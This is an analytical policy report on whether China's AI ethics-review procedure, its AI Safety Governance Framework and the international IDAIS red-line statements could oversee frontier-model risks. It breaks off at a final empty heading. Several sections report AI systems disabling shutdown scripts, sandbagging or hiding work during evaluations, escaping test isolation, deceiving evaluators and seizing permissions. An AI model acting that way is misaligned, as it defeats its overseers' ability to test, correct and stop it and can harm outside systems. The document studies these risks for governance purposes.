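# Could China's ethics review of AI be used to oversee the most dangerous risks of frontier models?

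## How China reviews the ethics of AI projects, and what overseeing frontier AI would require

China requires certain research and development projects to undergo a science and technology ethics review, which checks them for ethical risks. The company, university, hospital or institute doing the work carries out the first review itself, through an ethics committee. The government writes the rules, supervises the committees and arranges a second review by outside experts for a short list of sensitive work. The system covers human embryo research, animal experiments and software, and AI has had its own review rules since spring 2026.

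Officials framed the AI rules around fairly familiar harms. In *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), an explainer the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published that April, the drafters gave algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes as examples of growing ethical risk. Frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, raise the further worry that people might lose control of them or use them to cause mass harm. Chinese ethicists do write about very advanced AI. *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Fudan University report, examines the risks and ethics of an "age of superintelligence". But few authors anywhere have asked whether the review procedure itself could deal with the gravest dangers, so much of the answer has to come from reading the rules closely.

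### How the system arose

Ethics review in China began with life science and medicine. In *企业或需自设伦理委员会*, a note from the law firm Han Kun, Gu, You and colleagues (2023) described how gene editing and AI pushed regulators to look at research more widely, and how the policy papers issued from 2019 onwards gave general guidance but few practical steps for organisations. In March 2022 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics, which China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Norms of Science and Technology* (2022) called the country's first national-level guiding document on the subject. In September 2023 ten bodies, including the science and technology committee of the Central Military Commission, set out the working procedure in the trial Measures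 for Science and Technology Ethics Review (the 2023 Measures), which cover all fields and have been in force since 1 December 2023. A draft of separate rules for AI appeared in August 2025. Ten departments issued the final version, the trial Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (the 2026 AI Measures), on 20 March 2026, and it took effect that day. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) carried the announcement on 3 April.

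The 2026 AI Measures supplement the 2023 Measures, which still govern whatever the newer rules leave open under Article 35. Several of the firmer safeguards, including the minimum size of a committee and the majority needed for a decision, appear only in the 2023 text.

Ethics review of AI is still new in practice. In May 2026 the industry ministry began a pilot programme in the provinces that host national pilot zones for AI. Its tasks include writing provincial review rules and helping organisations set up committees. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) gave algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI as the reasons for the programme. At a press conference on 26 August, the vice-minister Xin Guobin said the ministry was organising trials of AI ethics review in several cities, as Chengdu Business Daily reported in *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查与服务实践*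 (2026).

### The government bodies

Two ministries share the lead. The Ministry of Science and Technology coordinates ethics oversight across all fields of research, runs the national platform on which organisations register their committees, and provides the secretariat of the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, which guides the whole system. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which is responsible for industrial policy, leads on AI. Article 29 of the 2026 AI Measures puts it in charge of AI ethics governance "together with relevant departments", and Article 36 makes it responsible for interpreting the rules. The two ministries jointly draw up the list of AI work that needs a second review. Direct supervision is spread more widely, with each central department overseeing its own sector and each province designating a department to oversee organisations in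 its territory.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, co-signed the 2026 AI Measures, but its main power over AI comes from running filing, a separate process of registration and security assessment that public AI services must complete. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, drafts technical standards. In September 2024 it published the first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which gives non-binding guidance on AI risks. TC260 has no part in approving research projects, and the 2026 AI Measures do not mention it. So expertise on extreme AI risk is partly on the cybersecurity side of the government, while the science and industry ministries are responsible for the review procedure.

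### One project, from application to follow-up

Suppose a privately owned company in Hangzhou plans to train a model that can work on software tasks for days without supervision, and accepts that the project needs review. The steps below come from the Chinese text of the 2026 AI Measures, reprinted in the Chinese Academy of Sciences newsletter *清风物语* (2026), and from the 2023 Measures, as issued in the Ministry of Science and Technology's *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (2023).

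The project lead applies to the company's own AI ethics committee with a project plan, a risk assessment that includes emergency plans, and a signed promise to follow the rules. The committee must have at least seven members, including people from outside the company, members of both sexes, and experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. Only AI organisations whose research touches ethically sensitive areas must have a committee, because Article 9 refers back to Article 4 of the 2023 Measures, which sets that limit. The commentary in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) omits this limit and describes the duty as universal. If the company has no committee, or its committee cannot handle the review, the project lead applies instead to a service centre, an outside body with government backing that reviews projects on commission.

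Next the committee decides whether to accept the application. If papers are missing, it must ask for all of them at once. The rules set no deadline for acceptance, and the 30 days allowed for the review begin only when the committee accepts the application.

When the committee accepts an application, it also chooses one of three review procedures, based on how likely and serious the ethical risks are and how urgent the work is. This choice greatly affects the Hangzhou project.

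- The general procedure requires a meeting of at least five members, drawn from the different fields of expertise. Outside advisers may speak but may not vote.
- The simplified procedure needs only two members, whom the chair picks. It is open to projects whose risks do not exceed those of daily life, to small changes in an approved plan that do not worsen the balance of risk and benefit, and to follow-up reviews where nothing major has changed. If the reviewers disagree, have doubts or reach a negative view, the case moves to a full meeting.
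- The emergency procedure, for public emergencies and similar situations, normally ends within 72 hours. Where the work also needs a second review by experts, the committee has 36 hours for its own part. The 2023 Measures count the experts' time within the 72 hours, which would leave them a day and a half.

A committee that saw the Hangzhou model as an ordinary programming tool could therefore send it through the simplified route, where two people might approve it. The text does not forbid this just because a model is capable. The committee makes the classification by judging the risk itself, using papers the applicant wrote.

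Under the general procedure, the committee has 30 days to decide. It may extend this period for complex cases if it states the new limit. Two-thirds of the members present must agree (four votes at a meeting of five), a threshold that comes from the 2023 Measures.

Article 16 sets out three outcomes: approval, revision followed by another review, or refusal. Geopolitechs' English translation renders the second as "approval after modification", but the Chinese phrase, 修改后再审, means that the applicant revises the project and submits it again, so the applicant has no permission until the committee has reviewed the revised version. The 2023 Measures list the same three outcomes plus approval after revision. The AI rules omit this fourth option, but their list ends in 等, roughly "and so on", so a committee might argue that it can still grant conditional approval.

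An applicant who disagrees with a decision has three working days to appeal to the same committee or service centre that made it. If the grounds are good enough, that body must make a new decision within seven working days.

Most projects need no further approval once the committee has approved them. But approval is only preliminary for the three types of AI development on the re-review list, an official annex. The company must then apply for expert re-review, unless an exemption for services under other regulation applies. Because it is privately owned, it applies to the department that Zhejiang province has designated, whereas a state-owned enterprise under central control would apply to a central ministry. The authority assembles at least five experts from outside the committee, who examine whether the committee's opinion followed the rules and was reasonable. They have 30 days from receipt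 of the application, and two-thirds of the whole panel must agree on the result. The authority may delegate the re-review to a service centre that did not carry out the first review. The company's committee then makes the final decision based on the experts' opinion.

So a listed project may spend 60 days under review, plus the time before acceptance, the time spent preparing the second application and any extension. The organisation must enter the project on the national platform within 30 days of approval.

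After approval, the committee reviews the project again, generally at least every 12 months, or every six months for listed work. Between reviews, the project lead must report changes in ethical risk. The committee can suspend or end the project. If the risk of a listed project changes greatly, both the review and the expert re-review start over.

### Why review starts from the project

The decision to review research projects goes back to the 2022 Opinions. *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists "governance at the source", with a focus on prevention, as their first requirement. Medical ethics committees already reviewed trial plans before anyone recruited a patient, because a later inspection cannot undo an injury. The 2023 Measures extended project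 review to other fields. A committee approves an "activity" with a plan, a budget and a person in charge, and an organisation that starts one without the approval it needs breaks the rules.

Unlike ethics review, most Chinese AI regulation focuses on services offered to users. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), a survey of the main AI rules, sets out who has to comply with each. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms apply to providers that use algorithms to push information to internet users in China. The 2023 deep-synthesis rules, which cover AI-generated text, voices and images, apply to those who provide such services online and those who supply the technology for them. Providers have to make a filing if their service can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The 2023 interim rules on generative AI explicitly exempt developers who do not offer their system to the public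 in China.

Tying the filing requirement to public services makes sense for online services, because the harms regulators had in mind, such as false or forbidden content, reach people through the service. With a frontier model, some of the worst dangers may come earlier. A company can train a powerful system, give it access to the company's computers and let it write code for months before any customer sees it. Without a public service, the company has nothing to file, but ethics review can in principle apply to the research project from the planning stage. This is the main reason to take ethics review seriously as a possible tool for overseeing frontier AI, even though it was designed with other risks in mind.

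However, AI development is hard to divide into projects for review. A medical trial has a protocol and an end date, but a frontier developer may train one base model, train it further in several directions, connect it to new tools and build dozens of products from it. The 2026 AI Measures do not settle where one activity ends and another begins. The Hangzhou company could apply once for its entire model programme or separately for each stage, and its choice would change what the committee sees.

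### Three kinds of extreme risk

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. For example, engineers might shut down a model that has already copied itself to rented servers abroad, where it continues to run. Human control has been a stated aim of Chinese AI ethics for some years. The norms published in the Ministry of Science and Technology's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021) give people the right to halt an AI system at any time and require that AI always remain under human control.

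Autonomy risk is the risk that an AI system working unsupervised for long periods takes harmful steps nobody authorised. A company might tell an AI agent to free up storage on its computers over a weekend, and find on Monday that the agent has deleted a hospital client's patient records. The staff can still switch the agent off, but they weren't watching when it acted. Autonomy risk can grow into loss of control if the system also resists correction, but a system can do serious damage without resisting.

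Catastrophic misuse occurs when people intentionally use AI to cause mass harm, for instance with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. A person with little training in biology might ask a model, step by step, how to make a virus spread more easily, and get correct answers. The model does what its user wants, so a committee that checked only whether users could control the system would find nothing wrong. The 2022 Opinions do touch on this danger, in the provision that research should not lend itself to misuse or abuse, or endanger public and biological security.

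The principles in Chinese ethics policy are therefore already broad enough to include all three risks. It is much less clear whether a committee following the steps described above would notice one of them in an actual project.

### Five tests

The following five tests are inferred from the nature of the three risks. No Chinese regulation contains them, and most would apply to any country's system for overseeing frontier AI.

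1. Does a duty apply before the danger arises? A model can do harm inside the laboratory, through the access its developers give it, and thieves can steal it before release. A duty that begins at public launch comes too late in such cases. Ethics review has the advantage here, since approval should come before the work starts. Its weakness is that the abilities of a model emerge during training, after the committee has read the plan.

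2. Does it catch the right projects? The duty has to cover the few training runs that might produce a dangerous system, whatever the developer intends to sell. It also has to leave most ordinary AI work alone, or the reviewers will spend their time on shopping assistants.

3. Do reviewers get evidence of dangerous capability? A written plan cannot show whether a finished model is able to help someone build a weapon or break into a power company's network. For that the reviewers need capability evaluations, which are tests of whether a model can do something dangerous, as distinct from checks of its ordinary outputs. A chatbot that politely refuses a harmful request may still have the knowledge to fulfil it, and a user may find a way to get at that knowledge.

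4. Can someone independent say no? Reviewers need the power to refuse, and enough distance from the developer to use it when a refusal would cost a great deal of money. The company in Hangzhou appoints and pays for its own committee. The rules require it to protect the committee's independence, which is a sensible requirement but hard for an outsider to verify.

5. Does anyone check afterwards? Developers retrain models, give them new tools and let them run for longer. Someone has to find out whether the company kept to what it promised, and to look again when the system becomes markedly more capable. If the only source of that information is the project lead's own report, the check depends on the person with the most to lose from it.

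A system could do well on four of these and still fail. An independent panel with full power to reject projects is of little use if the dangerous project never reaches it, or if the panel receives only a description of the intended product.

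## The extreme risks named in China's AI Safety Governance Framework

Reviewers are more likely to look for a danger that the government has already described. The main official description of loss of control, autonomy risk and catastrophic misuse is in the Safety Framework, which TC260 writes under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration and has revised every September since 2024. The document lists AI risks, pairs them with technical and administrative countermeasures, and advises developers and users. Most of it concerns ordinary problems such as biased training data or interrupted chip supplies, but each new version has given a larger share to extreme risks.

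### From a future possibility to reported incidents

Version 1.0 came out on 9 September 2024, during China's national cybersecurity week (Geopolitechs, *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) covers loss of control in a single sentence, the last entry in its list of risks. It says future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. It gives more detail on weapons, warning that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make and use nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and could help build cyber weapons that find and exploit software flaws automatically.

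TC260 proposed some countermeasures against weapons misuse but very little against loss of control. It advised developers to keep sensitive weapons data out of training and to trace how customers finally use a system. The measures in the section matching loss of control deal with discrimination and with emergency controls for AI in places like government departments and critical infrastructure. TC260 came closer to frontier oversight when it proposed that the authorities register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a certain threshold, and require safeguards from design onwards. It gave no number for the threshold.

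Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the new version kept the sequence of acquiring resources, self-replication and seeking power, but added a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it. This addition is awkward for project review, because a committee that approves a plan in January and looks again in December depends on the AI's abilities growing slowly enough for someone to report the change.

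TC260 also added a governance principle, "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control". Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the revision a "major leap" in the logic of governance because its central aim had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports this and the view of Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who read the principle as a guard against runaway AI that could threaten human survival. Both men wrote as outside interpreters, but Wang's commentary appeared on the Cyberspace Administration's own website, so the regulator was at least content for readers to take the principle that seriously.

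Version 2.0 expanded version 1.0's concern about weapons by explaining how the risk arises. Developers train models on very broad data, which may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and some systems can also look up further documents while answering. Extremists could use the combination to learn how to make such weapons. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, calls this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern training inevitably takes in knowledge with both civilian and military uses. The safeguard it quotes, excluding sensitive data from training, is unchanged from version 1.0. This safeguard doesn't fully address the risk version 2.0 describes, because a model that learns ordinary biology and chemistry from a broad dataset will still have some of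 the dangerous knowledge after the filtering.

Version 2.0 added countermeasures specifically for loss of control, proposing "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. The first principle in its new appendix on trustworthy AI called for a system of human control at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision.

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of cybersecurity week. The official announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration among the drafters. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes AI's move from answering questions to carrying out tasks. It says that AI has begun to show a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves, and that people should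 watch whether the speed and direction of progress escape human foresight and control. The summary printed with Thorbecke's column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), says that AI "may show" such a trend, but the Chinese wording, 已显现出, is firmer and means that the trend has already appeared.

Version 3.0 also describes misbehaviour in the present tense. To finish a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safeguards. Some models have gone as far as deceiving evaluators, hiding their real abilities or refusing users' instructions. A box in the text gives examples from industry reports:

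- Models told to shut down kept working, after rewriting or disabling the shutdown script.
- Models that noticed they were in an evaluation deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- Models trying to raise their test scores exploited configuration errors, broke out of isolation and intruded into real outside systems.

A separate entry covers agents, meaning AI systems that use tools and take actions to complete a task. TC260 wrote that an agent with a legitimate goal may form the intention to attack a computer system and carry out the attack itself, which in serious cases could cause large cybersecurity incidents without warning.

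These passages followed a summer of publicised incidents. The Straits Times reports that agents built by OpenAI escaped in July and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and that in August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, then ran reproduction tests in which some frontier models exceeded their authorisation and attacked real systems under certain conditions. Hu Naying, who helps run safety governance at CAICT's AI institute, described the results in 新华网's *AI越界警示* (2026). She cautioned that such cases do not prove that AI is generally out of control or has a will of its own, and that some of the tests had switched off the protections that public products carry. However, a model's deception can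 do damage even if the model does not intend to deceive anyone.

Her caution is reasonable, but it doesn't negate the drafters' main change. They had described a scenario in 2024, and in 2026 they could cite behaviour that testers had observed, including refusal to shut down, which is one element of loss of control.

The framework's opening principles also changed. Version 1.0 promised timely action against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights, and Version 3.0 adds risks to human survival and development. Version 3.0 also calls for active research into consensus rules for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, a subject on which Chinese and foreign scientists have proposed red lines. The verb is 研究 ("to study"), so TC260 has acknowledged the need for such rules without proposing any.

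### Inherent, application and derivative risks

Version 1.0 had two classes of risk. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, and application risks arise when people use it. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a note from a European standards project in China, explains that version 2.0 added a third class, derivative risks, which covers wider effects on society and the environment, such as job losses and pressure on energy supplies. Version 3.0 keeps all three classes.

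| Class in version 3.0 | What it covers | Extreme risks within it |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing facilities | Models that seize permissions, deceive evaluators or refuse instructions |
| Application | Misuse, abuse and failures in use | People launching AI-assisted cyberattacks; agents starting attacks on their own |
| Derivative | Effects on social structures, the environment, culture and ethical norms | AI escaping human control |

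Catastrophic misuse is the easiest extreme risk to place in the framework, because it belongs under application risks. Version 1.0 already listed weapons there, and version 3.0 includes the spread of cyberattack skills to people who can give instructions only in everyday language. One aggravating factor, the open release of models, is listed under inherent risks. Anyone can download the weights of an open-source model, which are the numbers that make it work, and TC260 notes that users may then remove its safeguards and that the developer cannot fix every copy.

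Autonomy risk falls into two classes. An AI agent that takes permissions nobody gave it shows an inherent flaw in the model, but if it then attacks a hospital's network, the attack counts as an application risk.

The Safety Framework splits loss of control in a way that matters more for ethics review. It classes early signs, such as a disabled shutdown script, as inherent risks, alongside hallucinations and other technical defects. It classes AI escaping human control as a derivative risk, alongside changes in culture and ethical norms. A committee could easily divide its work the same way, with engineers checking the model for defects and ethicists considering effects on society. The engineers might then treat a failed shutdown test as a bug to fix, while the ethicists discussed loss of control in the abstract and never saw the test result. The Safety Framework doesn't require this division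 of labour, but its classification makes it natural, so committee members would have to make an effort to avoid it.

### How the grading works

TC260 wants stricter measures for more serious risks, so it needs a way to rank them. Version 1.0 only introduced the idea of grading AI systems. Version 2.0 turned it into a method with five levels, which SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. An assessor considers three factors: where people use the AI, how intelligent it is, and on what scale they use it. The level determines which countermeasures are appropriate. Version 3.0 includes the three factors in its principles again and sets out grading principles in Appendix 1.

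The method is meant for other regulators to adapt to their own sectors. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for the method, according to Sheehan and Singer. They found the system still rather high-level and bureaucratic. According to the business publication China Briefing, the draft standard also has five levels, based on how probable a harm is and how severe it would be, and the strictest applicable requirement decides the overall level.

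The three factors suit a product already on the market. A medical chatbot with ten million users scores high on setting and scale even if the model behind it is mediocre. The Hangzhou company's model is harder to grade while it is still in training. It has no customers, so its scale of use is close to zero, and its setting is an internal programming project. Only the intelligence factor indicates danger. An assessor who averaged the three might give the model a modest grade at the stage when it could first escape the laboratory. Using the strictest result instead of an average would help, but only if the assessor had measured the model's abilities. However, the standard covers AI applications, and a model still in training is not yet an application.

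Everything then depends on testing. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described the intended system in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the national radio broadcaster's website, 央广网. Companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would make spot checks, with tests that change as the technology does. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the Cyberspace Administration's technical centre, said that China still urgently needs routine professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors and the strength of safety guardrails. Hu Naying wrote in 新华网 that methods for testing models during development, evaluating high-risk autonomous abilities and monitoring systems after deployment all need more work. Wang and Hu both work in the state's own technical bodies, and the tests they find lacking are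 the ones a reviewer of frontier projects would most want.

### The framework for agents

Appendix 2 of version 3.0 is a risk management framework for agents, longer than the other two appendices combined. The body of the document sorts the dangers of agents into four groups based on how an agent works.

An agent first needs an identity and permissions. An attacker may steal its credentials, or its owner may give it far more access than the job requires. The agent then interprets its instructions and makes a plan, which can go wrong because of a misunderstanding, a change in its surroundings or outside interference. It carries out the plan using tools and other software, any of which may be faulty or hijacked. Finally, it stores memories of what it has done, and an attacker can steal them or corrupt them so that the agent later makes bad decisions.

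Most of this concerns computer security, with the agent as either the target of an attack or a weak point. TC260's earlier report on agents had the same emphasis. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a briefing from an organisation that follows AI safety in China, found that the report dealt mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. But the report also included limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which Concordia AI took as a sign of some concern about loss of control. It proposed eight new standards, six of them for the following year or two, on subjects including security testing and cooperation between agents.

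Good permission controls would reduce autonomy risk whatever its cause. The agent that deleted patient records over a weekend could not have done so without access to them. Such controls are less reliable against a model that looks for ways around them, a behaviour that version 3.0 lists separately as an inherent risk.

Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, sees the attention to agents as part of a structural change in governance. In a China Central Television interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), he said that the internet used to carry information about the physical world into a virtual one, but now agents' actions in the virtual world affect the physical one.

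### What the Safety Framework means by ethics

Version 1.0 gives the strongest textual evidence that officials regard loss of control as an ethical risk, which would give an ethics committee an obvious reason to examine it. It lists three "ethical risks": discrimination and a widening gap in access to AI, disruption of the traditional social order, and AI becoming uncontrollable. In the same document, TC260 also advised developers to follow science and technology ethics from the start of a project, through means such as expert evaluation and ethics review, and called for review standards specific to AI.

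Together, those passages imply that ethics review should cover loss of control, though TC260 did not draw that conclusion. In its advice to developers, TC260 mentions ethics review as one of several good practices, without tying it to any particular danger. Its countermeasures for ethical risks would mostly help against discrimination.

Accounts of version 2.0 mostly use the word "ethical" for narrower harms. SESEC lists the framework's ethical concerns as the amplification of bias and threats to education and innovation. Jiang quotes a passage on human-like chatbots that describes users' emotional dependence as a source of "social and ethical risks". The use closest to catastrophic misuse appears in Sheehan and Singer, who report a concern with scientific ethics in biology and genetics as AI makes biological information more widely accessible.

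In version 3.0, TC260 defines derivative risks to include both AI's effects on ethical norms and the possibility that AI might escape human control. This links ethics to loss of control only loosely, since the same category also includes effects on the natural environment. Ethics comes up more concretely in the case of robots that provide companionship or nursing, where a lack of ethical rules could contribute to psychological harm and disputes over responsibility. The principle on preventing loss of control relies on laws and regulations, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, and does not include ethics review.

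So the Safety Framework connects loss of control to ethics by how it classifies the risk, and connects bias and emotional dependence to ethics by describing actual harms. The industry ministry gave the same two problems, algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence, as its reasons for the ethics review pilots. The Framework doesn't settle whether loss of control is a matter for ethics review or security testing. A committee that wanted to examine it could cite version 1.0. A developer who objected could argue that it belongs to security testing, because version 3.0 treats a model's refusal to shut down as a technical flaw.

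### Legal force and political backing

The Safety Framework is guidance, so developers can ignore it without breaking the law. Wen Yuheng still expects it to influence their behaviour. In the Chinese version of his interview, carried by 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), he compared it to a ruler that regulators can use when supervising companies. He argued that this gives companies a reason to assess themselves against it first, and that those that follow its recommendations will also earn more trust from users.

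Some evidence suggests that the guidance becomes firmer with time. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to implement it, and by October 2025 some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force. Sheehan and Singer use this record to argue that the document is aimed mainly at Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, even though TC260 also publishes it in English. They expect China to turn it into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States does with comparable guidance. Labelling is an easy case, however. It helps control online content, which they identify as the main motive behind China's binding AI rules so far, and companies can comply without giving up a model or delaying a training run, while a standard on loss of control might require developers to do both.

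The political signals grew stronger in 2026. Xi Jinping attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, for the first time according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. The Straits Times reports that he told the audience AI should "always remain under human control" and that the authorities should pay close attention to its intrinsic and derivative risks. Intrinsic and derivative risks are two of the Safety Framework's three classes, and together they include both the early signs of loss of control and loss of control itself. Version 3.0 of the framework, published two months later, has an almost identical phrase about human control among its principles.

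It is less clear how high the government ranks this danger among its many concerns about AI. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that before Anthropic's Mythos model appeared that spring, AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda, but that the government had not made up its mind about it. An earlier report from a large state-affiliated think tank, summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, acknowledged the risk of losing control of human-level AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Both assessments came before Xi's speech and the summer's incidents, so they may be out of date.

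How much the Framework matters for ethics review depends largely on which regulators use it as a standard. The Cyberspace Administration guided the drafting and can use the Framework when it supervises public AI services. The authorities that supervise ethics committees may also use it, but the 2026 AI Measures do not direct them to.

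## What Chinese scientists have called for in international safety dialogues

Several of China's best-known AI scientists have been more specific than TC260 about how governments should oversee dangerous models. They made their proposals in joint statements with foreign colleagues at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, started these meetings in October 2023. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five so far: Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026.

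At the first meeting, Bengio called on developers to "demonstrate the safety of their approach before training and deploying" AI systems, according to Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. The later statements mostly develop this basic demand by specifying what a developer would have to demonstrate, and to whom.

### The Beijing red lines

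In March 2024 the participants agreed on five red lines, which are limits that no AI system should cross. The key wording below comes from IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The examples of crossing each line are inferred from that wording.

- Autonomous replication or improvement. The line rules out any system that can "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The signatories included building a new system of similar or greater ability. A model that could rent a server and install itself there unaided would cross the line. A model that helped engineers train its successor would not, provided that people approved the work and took part in it.
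- Power seeking. No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". An agent might cross this line by giving itself administrator rights that its task does not require. "Unduly" leaves room for argument, because agents often need some extra access to finish a job.
- Assisting weapon development. A model must not "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or breach the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. Repeating textbook chemistry would hardly count. A tester would have to compare what people can do with the model and without it.
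- Cyberattacks. The ban covers any system that can "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". A model that only advises a human hacker would stay within this line, however good the advice.
- Deception. No system should "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines. A model that deliberately failed every test of its hacking skills would be a clear case.

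The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception are stricter than they first appear because they depend on what a system is able to do. A model that has never attacked anyone still crosses the cyberattack line if it could carry out an attack on its own that causes serious losses. On this reading, the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 matter as evidence of ability, even if they did the victims little harm.

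The signatories did not say how large a loss counts as serious, or how much help with a weapon counts as substantial. They wanted researchers to turn the red lines into usable tests before any system had a meaningful chance of crossing them. This work was still unfinished a year later, when Zhang called for more investment in research to define red lines, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

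### What developers would have to prove

The Beijing signatories wanted governments to immediately start registering AI models and training runs above some threshold of computing power or capability, so that each government would know which advanced systems exist within its borders. They also wanted governments to be able to stop dangerous systems from being distributed or operated. China's filing requirement doesn't cover models that are still in training.

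They also put the burden on developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the red lines. Acceptable evidence included rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs. A company applying for ethics review in China already has to write a risk assessment, but it can describe a risk and a plan for managing it without proving that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

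The Venice meeting in September 2024 concentrated on enforcement, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) describes a procedure that starts with early-warning thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model may be close to a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Outside auditors would have enough access to the developer's staff, systems and records to check its claims. States could then require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or deployed it.

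After deployment, the developer would keep monitoring the model, and automatic checks could shut it down if someone used it outside the conditions assumed in the safety case. The signatories also asked national authorities to prepare for emergencies through incident reporting, contingency plans and tripwires, which are pre-agreed warning signs that trigger a response.

Expert re-review is the closest thing in China's ethics rules to the Venice procedure, since both require outside experts to review a developer's work before it can proceed. But the Venice review would begin when a model's measured ability passed a threshold, while China's re-review applies to three listed kinds of work. The Venice signatories also wanted experts to judge whether the system is safe, whereas a Chinese panel examines whether the ethics committee's opinion followed the rules and was reasonable.

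In Shanghai in July 2025, the participants discussed deception by AI systems. They wrote that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine" their creators' efforts at safety and control. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that earlier statements had treated such risks as largely in the future, and interprets the change as a sign of greater urgency. Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the statement. The participants asked governments to make safety evaluations and monitoring mandatory for advanced models. They also called for red lines that outsiders could verify and for research into systems designed to be safe from the start. If models can deceive their testers, the Venice procedure becomes harder to carry out, because a safety case built on test results could make a model look safer than it is.

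### Misuse and the London statement

The London meeting, held from 17 to 19 April 2026, was mainly about catastrophic misuse. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) includes the full statement in Chinese and English. The signatories predicted that within a year, non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some cyberattack capabilities previously limited to states. They saw the same pattern in biology, developing more slowly.

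For cyberattacks, the signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that would trigger testing before deployment and, where necessary, a delayed release. They asked for a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They also wanted developers of the most capable models to check users' identities. For biology, their proposals included mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and, for open models, filtering the most dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data. They accepted that filtering alone would not be a lasting solution, but thought it might slow the spread of dangerous abilities while developers worked on stronger safeguards.

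They also proposed tiered oversight, similar to the biosafety levels that require stricter containment in laboratories handling more dangerous organisms. The authorities would get early access to models that might help someone make a biological weapon and would test them, "so consequential judgements are not left to developers alone". China's ethics review leaves the first judgement, and usually the only one, to a committee that the developer appoints or to a service centre. Regulators who copied the biosafety levels would have to assign each AI model to a tier based on what it can do, even if its developer intended it for something harmless.

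### The absence of ethics review

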